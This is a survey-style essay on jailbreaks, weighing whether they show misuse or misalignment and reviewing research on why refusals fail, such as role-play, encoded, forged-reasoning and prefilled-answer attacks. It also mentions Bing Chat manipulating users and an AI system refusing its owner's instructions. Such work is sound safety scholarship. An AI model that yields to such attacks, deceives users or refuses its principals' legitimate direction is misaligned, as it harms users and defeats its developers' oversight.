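The fourth claim depends on a strict standard for learning a rule, though it sounds like a truism. By that standard, a model has learned a rule only if no prompt can talk it out of following the rule, and hardly any person would qualify either. By a looser standard, a model that refuses in ordinary use may have learned the rule imperfectly and still hold the value behind it to some degree. People who disagree about whether a jailbroken model has bad goals are disagreeing about which standard to use.

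People who see jailbreaks as misuse reject the fifth premise. They point out that the user supplies the harmful aim in a jailbreak, so the model's compliance is weak evidence of what it would do unasked.

To conclude that a catastrophe could follow, one must accept all seven steps and also Alexander's premise that a single failure of a strong enough system could be disastrous. Each step is uncertain, and there is a separate dispute about how much the whole argument should raise anyone's estimate of that risk.

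## The case that jailbreaks are misuse and show obedience to users

In early 2023, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, asked readers to stop calling prompt exploits misalignment. It argued that when a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, the user has engineered that outcome, and the model didn't produce it unprompted. It even described exploits as small attempts at alignment, since the user is steering a capable but unwilling model towards what the user wants. The post also objected on tactical grounds, arguing that if people who feared AI kept mocking OpenAI over screenshots, the researchers building these systems would stop listening, even to warnings they needed to hear.

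### A standard that grandmothers fail

According to the post, OpenAI's critics were applying an unusually strict standard: a product must never do what its maker dislikes, even if the customer wants it to. Nobody holds kitchenware to that standard, and people don't meet it either. If a grandmother fell for a con artist's trick, the writer would still call her aligned in the sense that matters for human survival.

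This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one successful trick proves a model has no values, but it is weaker when little trickery is needed. A reader pointed out that we don't consider a grandmother dangerous if someone would have to drug her to make her violent, but we do if a mild insult is enough. The chatbots of 2023 were easy to jailbreak. Finding a good jailbreak could take skill, but unlike a con artist, who has to start again with each new victim, anyone could reuse a shared prompt, and the best ones worked on nearly every forbidden question.

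Another reader thought software was a better comparison than kitchenware, because attackers can be anonymous and can try everything. It would be hard to persuade a person that she is in a video game and has to hit her neighbour, but the same story might well work on a chatbot connected to a machine that can hit people. A third reader noted that the law restricts who may buy a knife and where they may carry it.

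The post also addressed Scott Alexander's argument that OpenAI had tried hard to control its chatbot and failed. Its writer guessed that the safeguards were meant to protect the company's reputation by keeping offensive text out of ordinary conversations, and that OpenAI didn't care much whether a determined user could extract a bomb recipe that was already in print. If a user gets offensive text only after a long struggle, or by having the chatbot write in code, everyone can see that the user is at fault. On this view, the early jailbreaks are very weak evidence about OpenAI's competence.

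That may be right about ChatGPT's first weeks, but it fits GPT-4 less well, since OpenAI had trained that model against jailbreaks. The claim also risks becoming impossible to refute. If we infer a company's real intentions from its system's behaviour, as one critic of the post complained, then no misbehaviour could ever count as misalignment.

Both sides of the discussion could agree on one case. Microsoft's newly released Bing Chat had been arguing with users and trying to make them doubt plain facts. Nobody seemed to have crafted an input to produce this behavior, and it served neither Microsoft's purposes nor the users'. The participants who raised the case thought it was much closer to a real alignment failure than a chatbot tricked into saying a racist word. In a jailbreak, someone designs the input to get an output they want.

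### Control by whoever spoke last

Later in 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope made obedience central to the argument in an essay for an online debate about pausing AI development. He held that AI systems will probably be much easier to control than people, because developers have methods that parents and employers lack. Developers can try thousands of prompts on a model and reset it after each one, so it keeps no memory of the experiments. They can also choose the reward for every action in training and directly alter the model's internal activity.

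Pope counted prompting as one of these means of control, so he saw a jailbreak as a contest between two controllers. The developer trains a model not to insult people, and users who want insults write a prompt to get them. The developer then trains the model again, and the users write a longer prompt. By Pope's count, the DAN prompt had reached version 11. The model typically behaves according to whichever technique was applied most recently. Pope wrote that concluding from this that AI systems are inherently hard to control is like watching ping-pong and deciding that the balls inherently tend to turn around shortly after being hit.

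The rule that the latest technique wins can't be quite right. Every user request comes after the developer's training, so if the rule always held, a plain request would be enough and nobody would need a jailbreak. Yet in Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 refused nearly every plain question about illegal activity and answered more than half of them under an average jailbreak. The ping-pong comparison doesn't explain why training was so much more effective against plain requests than against jailbreaks.

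Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, repeated the point in a joint essay. They said it made no sense to treat jailbreaks as a sign of uncontrollable AI, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Sam Marks objected to that sentence in a comment on Steven Byrnes's reply to the essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Marks wrote that the developer had wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever the input, but a little hostile pressure was enough to make it say them. Marks concluded that the developer had failed at alignment, even if the attacker had succeeded. Another commenter, Noosphere89, answered that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, and that this shows humans can still control the model.

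Noosphere89 uses "control" to mean that some person can steer the system, while Marks uses it to mean that the person responsible for the system can. A bank that lets a chatbot look up accounts needs Marks's kind of control. If a caller talks the chatbot into reading out a stranger's balance, a person was steering it the whole time, but the bank has still had a breach. A reader of the LessWrong post had made the same point with the example of a stolen phone, which we want to stay locked even though the thief is now its user.

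Sometimes the person giving the orders isn't the user. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, described an assistant with access to someone's email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant may hand over the owner's private data after reading it. An assistant that does this obeys a stranger against the wishes of both its developer and its user. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* proposes "robust reasonable compliance" as the meaning of alignment, and compliance with whoever wrote last is neither robust nor reasonable.

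Marks also offered a different explanation for jailbreaks. A model may keep the base model's habit of continuing a text in the most likely way. If so, a role-play jailbreak succeeds because the forbidden answer is the likely next part of the story, and the user's wishes matter only because the user chose the story. When the likely continuation is something the user doesn't want, an obedient model would hold back, while a model with this habit would carry on. Bing Chat's quarrels look more like this habit than obedience, although a few notorious conversations aren't enough evidence to decide between the two explanations.

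Still, Pope and Belrose have a point against anyone who sees a jailbreak as a machine escaping human control. A chatbot that stops following its rules when a user tells it a story isn't resisting human direction to pursue its own plan.

It is less clear how reassuring this is about later systems. Pope and Belrose expected each generation of controllable AI to help people control the next, even far beyond human ability. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under Byrnes's post, accepted this if each generation is properly aligned with the one before. But people might only manage to monitor a system closely enough to get useful work from it safely. That weaker kind of control might not carry forward, since any system cleverer than its overseers could be behaving well only until it gets a task they cannot check. This could be true even of a system that is easy to steer with a prompt.

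Byrnes didn't discuss jailbreaks in the post. His main objection was that a method of control protects nobody unless people use it. Even if the technical problem had an easy solution, somebody might build an AI that strongly wants some result in the world, because they want that result themselves, think AI deserves aims of its own, or are curious to see what happens. Byrnes also objected that Pope and Belrose relied on features of current language models. A system that kept learning as it worked, as a brain does, would have changed since its last safety test. Belrose replied that their case didn't depend on language models and would hold wherever developers can adjust a network's parameters directly. If Byrnes is right, his objection applies to both sides of the jailbreak dispute, because we could learn little about a very different kind of machine from either the obedience or the brittleness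 of chatbots in 2023.

Pope himself didn't think obedient AI was safe. He feared that governments and rich companies could buy unlimited loyal intelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. The philosopher Inchul Yum goes further and argues that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe because it makes AI systems easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini doubts that conclusion in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. Yum's worry is strongest if alignment means doing what the current user asks. A system that also resisted the wrong users would be less useful to criminals. This is one more reason not to count a successful jailbreak as good news about control.

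### Harm that a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat jailbreaks as misuse, but their argument doesn't rely on the model's obedience. In their essay with the philosopher Seth Lazar, they argued that preference training had succeeded at what it was good for. Earlier models produced bigoted text for people who hadn't asked for any, which made them unfit for public use. ChatGPT mostly didn't, and a user who wanted such text had to make an effort to get it.

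Training of this kind did not stop skilled attackers, but Narayanan and colleagues thought no such training could have. A government can train its own model, and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to remove the refusals from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and alter. They suggested judging an ordinary chatbot's refusals as we judge content moderation on social media, where single failures rarely do much damage and a company can block repeat offenders. For assistants with access to private data, they accepted the comparison with software security, where one failure can be a disaster. They expected the moderation comparison to fit less well as AI systems gained autonomy.

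In a footnote, they extended the argument to AI that seeks power for itself. They wrote that people using AI to do harm will be a serious threat before any rogue AI is, and that since model alignment can't stop those people, it doesn't matter whether it would stop a rogue AI. This doesn't follow. Refusals are useless against someone who can remove them, but what a model learned in training could matter a great deal when it runs unaltered inside the company that built it.

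Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued, more fundamentally, that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. They gave the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone into opening a malicious link. The email may be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. Suppose that one in every thousand people who ask for such a note is a fraudster and that all the requests look alike. The model must either turn away 999 honest people for each fraudster or help the fraudster too. Better values wouldn't help it choose, because it lacks the information to tell them apart.

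The same is true of much propaganda. Research has found that true but misleading stories contributed about fifty times as much as false ones to vaccine hesitancy among people on social media. A propagandist could therefore ask a truthful model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Neither case requires a jailbreak. The best defences are located where the harm would occur, such as filters that scan incoming mail, lists of malicious sites, and staff who look at an account's whole history instead of a single request.

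Safety engineers have traditionally judged a system in its setting, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. The safety case for a self-driving car, for example, covers the roads and speed limits it will meet. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models tend instead to assess what a model can do in general.

The argument about context works for ambiguous jailbreak requests but not for flagrant ones. No further facts would make it acceptable to give a stranger a recipe for a nerve agent, and the most careful critics of safety training rest their case on requests of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor made exceptions themselves, notably for sexual images of children, which a model should refuse whatever the context. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding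 system or the place of use, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. In practice they disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor said that training models to refuse is worthwhile.

In 2024 they called jailbreaks potentially fixable and set them aside as a lesser problem. A year later, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the brittleness of refusals inherent and unlikely to be fixable. They again gave missing context as the reason. They considered giving the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information, but rejected the idea because it would create new opportunities to steal data. Missing context explains why a model helps a fraudster who asks for a normal email, but not why a model that has just refused an obviously criminal request grants it when the user adds a story.

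In the same essay they argued that the main defence against misaligned AI also lies downstream. They called catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that steals paperclips because it was told to hurry, for example, would not be given more responsibility. Jailbreaks raise a doubt about this argument, because GPT-4's excellent record on plain questions about crime did not predict how it would behave when the questions were disguised. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is why they want several layers of defence, including human control over consequential decisions.

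By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were defending this position against calls for the government to restrict what AI companies release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argued that restrictions would gain little time because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, and that the money should go into hardening the likely targets. They conceded that attackers can adopt AI faster than institutions can, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk because they lack proper downstream defences.

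*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and US officials soon heard that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken it and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer to comply. Anthropic called the fault narrow, while the government stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it.

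Willison (2026) relayed an account by the security specialist Kate Moussouris that the researchers had got past a refusal by asking for ordinary code repair. If that is accurate, the case raises the same problem as phishing. Programmers need a model that fixes security holes, but attackers can use a fix to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. CNAS recommended judging each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working over long tasks, how dangerous the things it unlocks are, and how many people could use it. The last two criteria depend heavily on the world outside the model.

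### Doing without the distinction

All these replies assume that misuse and misalignment are different problems. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he described as a provocation, Richard Ngo, who worked on the question while at OpenAI, suggested dropping the distinction. While AI systems are tools, it is easy to say that a person used one to do harm. Once they are agents, misusing one will mean telling it to go and do something on its own, and what follows may look the same as if the AI had thought of it first. The two cases differ in how they begin, but Ngo doubted that this was what mattered most.

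The technical work also overlaps. Developers need much the same tools to watch for misbehaving models as to watch for malicious users. A model that hides its aims until the right moment poses a similar problem to one in which somebody has planted a secret trigger, because in both cases a rare input completely changes the model's behaviour. Ngo's third parallel is with jailbreaks. People who fear misalignment worry that one AI could send another a message that leads it to do something bad, and Ngo pointed out that this is the jailbreaking problem with an AI in the user's place. A commenter in the debate about Pope and Belrose's essay had raised the same possibility, and added that a model in training might learn to trick its reward model.

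Ngo thought policy should depend more on who causes the harm than on whether it is labelled misuse or misalignment. For example, states have built some of the worst biological weapons and will have powerful AI whether or not models are open, so open models might do more for defence. Discussions of AI-assisted biological weapons usually focus instead on terrorists using freely available models, which suggests keeping the models closed. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one obscure server is a different problem from one that runs throughout an army. Ngo proposed thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders might not know whether the humans or the AI systems were in charge, and often they wouldn't need to know in order to respond.

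If Ngo is right, jailbreaks shouldn't be left out of a discussion of AI takeover just because they are misuse. The easy obedience that reassured Pope would be part of the danger, because any persuasive message, including one from another machine, could recruit the system into someone's coalition.

The part of the reply about evidence still holds. Because a jailbreak starts with a person who wants the forbidden thing, it can show how readily a system joins someone else's project, but it is very weak evidence of how often a system would start one. Estimating the chance of a takeover requires both numbers, and Ngo's proposal gives no way to derive the second from the first. Who starts the project also matters for prevention. Checking customers' identities and banning their accounts will stop some human plotters, but would do nothing about an AI that had started alone on its developer's own computers.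 Most jailbreaks also have nothing to do with seizing power. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock may have misused it, but hasn't formed a coalition in Ngo's sense.

Preventing misuse may even conflict with preventing misalignment. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) blamed safeguards against misuse for a recent episode in which an AI system in effect refused to do what the writer's co-founder told it. simeon_c argues that no human could withstand the sustained and sophisticated manipulation that the latest models are trained to resist, and that a mind made that resistant becomes paranoid about anything near a forbidden subject. This is one person's reading of one incident, and the post's talk of trauma is speculative. But if the diagnosis is even partly right, training a model harder to resist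 its users could make it less willing to accept correction from its owners. A developer who had stopped distinguishing misuse from misalignment would struggle to notice that trade-off.

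## Why refusals fail on unfamiliar prompts

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the best-known explanation of why safety training holds up much better against plain requests than against jailbreaks. They gave two reasons for the failures and tested each by designing new attacks around it.

### Two causes

One cause is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On most prompts it can do all three. But an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very improbable way, and the model may then fail to refuse. Wei and colleagues thought the DAN jailbreak worked this way, with dense instructions that exploited the training to obey and a script-like format that made it natural for the model to continue in character.

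The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A base model learns from a huge range of text, including rare languages, ciphers and file formats. Safety training uses far fewer prompts, and most of them probably look like ordinary questions. The model can therefore understand some kinds of input that its safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 had learned to read requests written in a standard computer encoding that looks like gibberish to a person.

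Wei and colleagues tried about 30 kinds of prompt on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They began with 32 forbidden requests that the developers already knew about, half from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They read the answers themselves and counted an attack as successful if the model addressed the forbidden request, even if the information was inaccurate. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each kind of prompt succeeded.

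| Kind of prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A popular role-play jailbreak | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Encoded request | 3 | 34 | 38 |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The strongest attacks combined several simple ones. The best of them worked on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4, and another worked on 84% with Claude. To check that they hadn't merely tuned their attacks to those requests, the researchers had GPT-4 write 317 more, kept only those that both models refused when asked plainly, and didn't look at the requests until they had collected the models' answers. At least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of these new requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

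A control experiment supports the idea of competing objectives. One attack gave GPT-4 style rules that a normal refusal would break, and it answered 25% of the forbidden requests. When the researchers reversed the rules, it answered none. The two prompts were equally odd, so oddness alone can't explain the difference.

A single kind of test can be misleading, as the columns for GPT-3.5 and Claude show. Encoded requests rarely worked on GPT-3.5, but only because it couldn't read them; 91% of its answers were too confused to classify. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play jailbreak. It also refused a harmless request in the same form. Claude seems to have learned to refuse requests in that format, which didn't protect it from attacks in other formats.

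Still, GPT-4 refused 66% of the encoded requests and Claude 56%. If their safety training contained few prompts like these, as Wei and colleagues supposed, then refusal carried over to very unfamiliar text more than half the time. So refusals become less reliable as the wording gets stranger, but they don't depend entirely on familiar wording. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, and they acknowledged that they had confirmed both causes only indirectly.

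### Why a bigger model would not be enough

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, so a larger network trained on the same rewards faces the same conflict. They pointed to RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, though experiments suggest that this penalty plays a modest part. They thought a full solution might require teaching human values from the start, while the model is still learning to predict text.

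Scale could make mismatched generalisation worse, because safety training has to cover each new kind of input that a model learns to read. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode ROT13 would fail to detect a dangerous request written in it.

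This argument is about scale alone, so it allows for improvement by other means. A model that can decode a message could use the same ability to identify the request it contains, but it is unclear whether training can get it to do so before it answers.

Researchers still start from these two causes, though the explanation isn't settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but says the real reasons for the failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of mismatched generalisation to attacks that a model resists individually but may not resist in combination.

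### A promise and an accident

Millière's philosophical account focuses on competing objectives, which he considers the hardest weakness to fix. Developers want a chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict. People face conflicting norms all the time too, but they are much harder to manipulate, which Millière attributes to their ability to deliberate.

He takes an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you come across a serious accident where nobody else is helping. You ought to keep your promise and you ought to help, but you can't do both. Ross called each of these a prima facie duty, meaning one that counts unless a weightier duty overrides it. Your friend will wait for an hour, whereas somebody at the roadside may die, so all things considered you ought to stop. If an ambulance had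 already arrived and your friend was waiting for medicine, you ought to keep going.

A model might learn from thousands of examples to keep appointments, and from thousands of others to help the injured, without ever learning to weigh one against the other. According to Millière, it will then do whichever the wording of the situation triggers more strongly. If the description dwells on the disappointment of a friend waiting at lunch, the model might keep the appointment instead of helping an injured person. Preference training gives a model dispositions, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, that an attacker can set against each other. Millière thinks many jailbreaks do this by making helpfulness vivid and harm remote.

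Millière argues that models can usually identify an attacker's absurd story as implausible if someone asks them about it, so a failure to notice the absurdity doesn't seem to explain why the attack works. Some effective attacks also use plausible stories, and the conflict between helping and avoiding harm would remain even if those stories were true. For example, a student might really need help with an assignment that calls for something harmful.

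Con artists fool people too, but Millière argues that their tricks work mostly when people are too hurried, tired or upset to stop and think. Employees can learn to recognise the situation and ask what would happen if they said no. A computer doesn't get tired or upset, so he sees no reason to accept one that resists manipulation only as well as people do.

That explains why deliberation helps, but the comparison between people and models favors people more than it appears to. An attacker can try ten thousand stories on a model, starting afresh each time, whereas a bank clerk would remember the earlier attempts. Millière doesn't compare people and models under equal conditions, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

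Millière considers two more objections. The first is that deliberation might be unnecessary, since researchers have tried to harden models by intervening directly on their internal activity. He replies that attackers can get round these methods too, and that they make models refuse far more harmless requests. The second is that deliberation wouldn't stop every attack, which he readily accepts. Some attacks use meaningless strings of characters and don't exploit any conflict between norms, but he thinks a separate filter can catch those fairly easily.

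### Teaching a model to think about the rules

By the time Millière's paper appeared, companies had released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps look like the deliberation he had found missing. He acknowledged that OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4 on a standard test, but argued that reasoning models still couldn't deliberate reliably about norms.

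His main evidence was a handful of conversations with R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. In some, R1's reasoning included a safety concern, but the model gave the harmful answer anyway. In another, it refused in its final answer, but had already given the forbidden information in its reasoning, which users could read. These are hand-picked examples from one model, which DeepSeek had trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. They show that skill at reasoning doesn't automatically make a model reason well about harm. A model trained specifically to reason about harm might behave differently.

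OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes such training. Under earlier methods, developers used written safety rules only to decide which answers to reward, and the model had to work out the rules from examples. OpenAI wanted the model to learn the rules directly. It began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, gave it prompts along with the safety rules relevant to each, and had it write out its reasoning and an answer. People wrote the rules but none of these answers. A second model, which could see the rules, filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples to teach it to recall and apply the rules without a reminder. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with the second model scoring the answers.

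OpenAI trained o1 in this way, and the model's system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares it with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. On a difficult set of forbidden requests, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless questions that sound dangerous (94% against 92%), which suggests that it didn't improve by refusing more of everything. Red-teamers who talked to both models without knowing which was which rated o1 safer in about 60% of the conversations that produced something unsafe, and GPT-4o safer in 28%.

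OpenAI's announcement also includes an example in which a user sends o1 an illicit request in ROT13, the cipher that GPT-4 had struggled to read. The model decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, checks the relevant rules and refuses. Wei and colleagues correctly forecast that later models would read the cipher, but in this example the new ability helped the safeguard as well as the attacker, because decoding the message turned an unfamiliar prompt into a familiar one. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows only that this can happen.

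In an open contest, however, 6% of attempts to get violent or self-harm text succeeded against o1, compared with about 3.5% against GPT-4o. OpenAI found that once an attacker got past a refusal, o1 wrote longer and more detailed answers, which the automatic grader more often scored as severe. If that explains the higher rate, o1's refusals may have been no easier to break, but breaking them could do more damage. Millière noted that o1 still failed against 28% of the most effective attacks on a standard benchmark. He called deliberative alignment promising and took its success as support for his diagnosis.

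In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz pointed out that people had designed most of those attacks for models that don't reason about rules, so new ones were sure to follow. His deeper worry was that the method does nothing to make a system well-meaning, though it helps a well-meaning system avoid mistakes in applying a rulebook.

### How far reasoning helps

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed that reasoning helps, but has found familiar limits. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two early versions of o1 reason for longer without training them against the attacks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but only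 if attackers couldn't see the reasoning. If they could, longer reasoning made the models less robust, which fits Millière's example of a refusal that came too late.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the extra reasoning helps more the closer the parts of an attack are to the model's training data. Models that are already fairly robust therefore gain the most. This is mismatched generalisation again in a milder form, because reasoning can extend what safety training taught only when the model recognises something in the attack.

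It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from deliberation in Millière's sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which training on simple reasoning gave comparable safety. If the benefit came from carefully weighing norms, we would expect training on simple reasoning to do worse. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined weaker models that had learned to reason about safety from stronger ones, and attributed remaining unsafe behaviour to the base model. Using that attribution while the models were answering made them safer. If the attribution is right, some of the base model's unsafe behaviour survived the new training, at least in these weaker models.

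### Judging the speaker by style

A model also needs to take into account who gave each instruction. OpenAI trained o1 to prioritise OpenAI's instructions over those of developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions over users'. In one harmless test, models were told to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, and a user tried to trick them into revealing it. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time and o1 95%.

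The ranking depends on labels that the software attaches to each part of the conversation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that these labels have surprisingly little effect on models. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025 with an attack that disguises an outsider's text as the model's own reasoning. The models answered at most 4% of 313 forbidden requests when the requests were made plainly or inside standard jailbreaks. Under the new attack, GPT-5 and its smaller versions answered 17% to 52%, and the other three models answered more than 80%.

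Absurd justifications in the forged reasoning worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). The attack depended on how the text sounded. When the researchers had another model rephrase the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity which source it attributed text to. They trained the classifier on identical passages under different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled an entire innocent conversation about gardening as the user's words. The classifier still gave an average probability of 85% that the parts written like reasoning were the model's own reasoning. Across 626 attempted jailbreaks, the success rate rose with how strongly the model attributed the forged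 text to itself, from 9% at the lowest levels to 90% at the highest.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an attack like this. It can detect that the text comes from an outsider, which would protect it however the attacker phrased the text. Or it can recognise a pattern from its training, which protects it only until someone finds a new pattern. They conclude that current defences rely on recognising patterns. Training a model to distrust anything that sounds like reasoning would also make it distrust its own reasoning and lose some of the benefit.

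This is a problem for Millière's remedy, because deliberation can't protect a model that mistakes an attacker's conclusion for the result of its own deliberation. Training a model to trust its reasoning also gives attackers a reason to imitate that reasoning. But the finding covers only part of the problem. Ye and colleagues used their classifier on four mid-sized models, and their theory is about impersonation, which a request in cipher doesn't involve.

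### The same model under two wordings

In the restyling experiment, the same model received the same forbidden request with essentially the same argument for granting it, yet it complied six times as often with one wording as with the other. Its values, whatever they were, were the same in both cases. The change in style led it to interpret the prompt as a different kind of text.

A model whose conduct depends heavily on phrasing may have no stable values, but its failures alone can't establish that. One model might give real weight to preventing harm but often fail to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, while another gives it no weight and has merely learned which prompts to decline. Both would refuse plain requests. If both also answered 40% of encoded ones, seeing an encoded request succeed would be no evidence for one description over the other.

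Evidence about values has to come from cases where the model has clearly recognised the harm. Millière's conversations with R1 come closest, since R1 mentioned the danger in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. But a model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. In *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, Scott Alexander places o1's written reasoning somewhere between its "innermost self" and a by-product. He says the model thinks less well without it, but nobody knows how much of the model's underlying thinking it reflects.

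The o1 cipher example is evidence against the claim that safety training was superficial, because the model refused as soon as it had worked out what the user wanted. But OpenAI had trained it to consult the rules this way, and someone who didn't care about the victims could reach the same refusal by following the same rules.

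## How deep refusal training goes inside the network

Researchers find out how much safety training changed inside an open-weight model by comparing its word choices and internal activity with those of the base model it came from.

### A change of style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from learning to predict text, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They used "alignment" to mean everything that turns a base model into an assistant, so refusing was only a small part of it.

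If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to teach a base model to answer well. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

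The model was less good at refusing. Only 13 of the training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the user didn't state that intent.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They had a trained model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the trained model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words that set a tone or organise an answer, such as "However", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models'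 predictions also became more similar as an answer went on.

Lin and colleagues got base models to act as assistants without further training, using a written instruction and three sample answers. On their tests, a 70-billion-parameter base model prompted this way matched or beat the chat version that its developer, Meta, had trained with human feedback.

The percentages understate the change, because the base model predicts each word from what the trained model has already written. For example, the trained model might begin with "Sorry" where the base model would have begun with "Sure". The base model may then predict every later word of the apology, even though it would have complied with the request if it had written the whole reply itself.

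The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters have offered three kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that few parameters have to change, and that a good prompt can have the same effect. A change could be small by one of these measures and large by another. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), such studies show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of ordinary training is superficial.

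### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked specifically at refusals. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that serves as a penalty in RLHF, but computed it separately for each token of an answer. For the token in position k it is:

D_k = Σ P_trained(v) × ln( P_trained(v) / P_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, given the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. Suppose only two openings are possible. The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the trained model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence at the first position is then about 2.2. If both models would continue the same way after "Sure", the divergence at the second position is zero. In this example, training has made the harmful answer unlikely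 to start, but an answer that does start with "Sure" continues just as it would have in the base model.

The real models came close to this pattern. Qi and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer, then compared how the trained and base versions of two small models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, predicted each token of those answers. The predictions diverged far more over the first few tokens than later on. The trained Llama model began its response with one of two stock apologies 96.1% of the time.

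Even a base model becomes much safer when its response has to begin like a refusal. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests when no opening was supplied, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin with an apology and "but I cannot". It had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows such words. Safety training could therefore make a model score well by making those words likely and changing little else.

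When the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for the trained model to continue, the attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50% as they supplied more of the answer.

Qi and colleagues thought ordinary training would miss this weakness. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with an apology, it almost never starts the harmful answers that would expose the problem.

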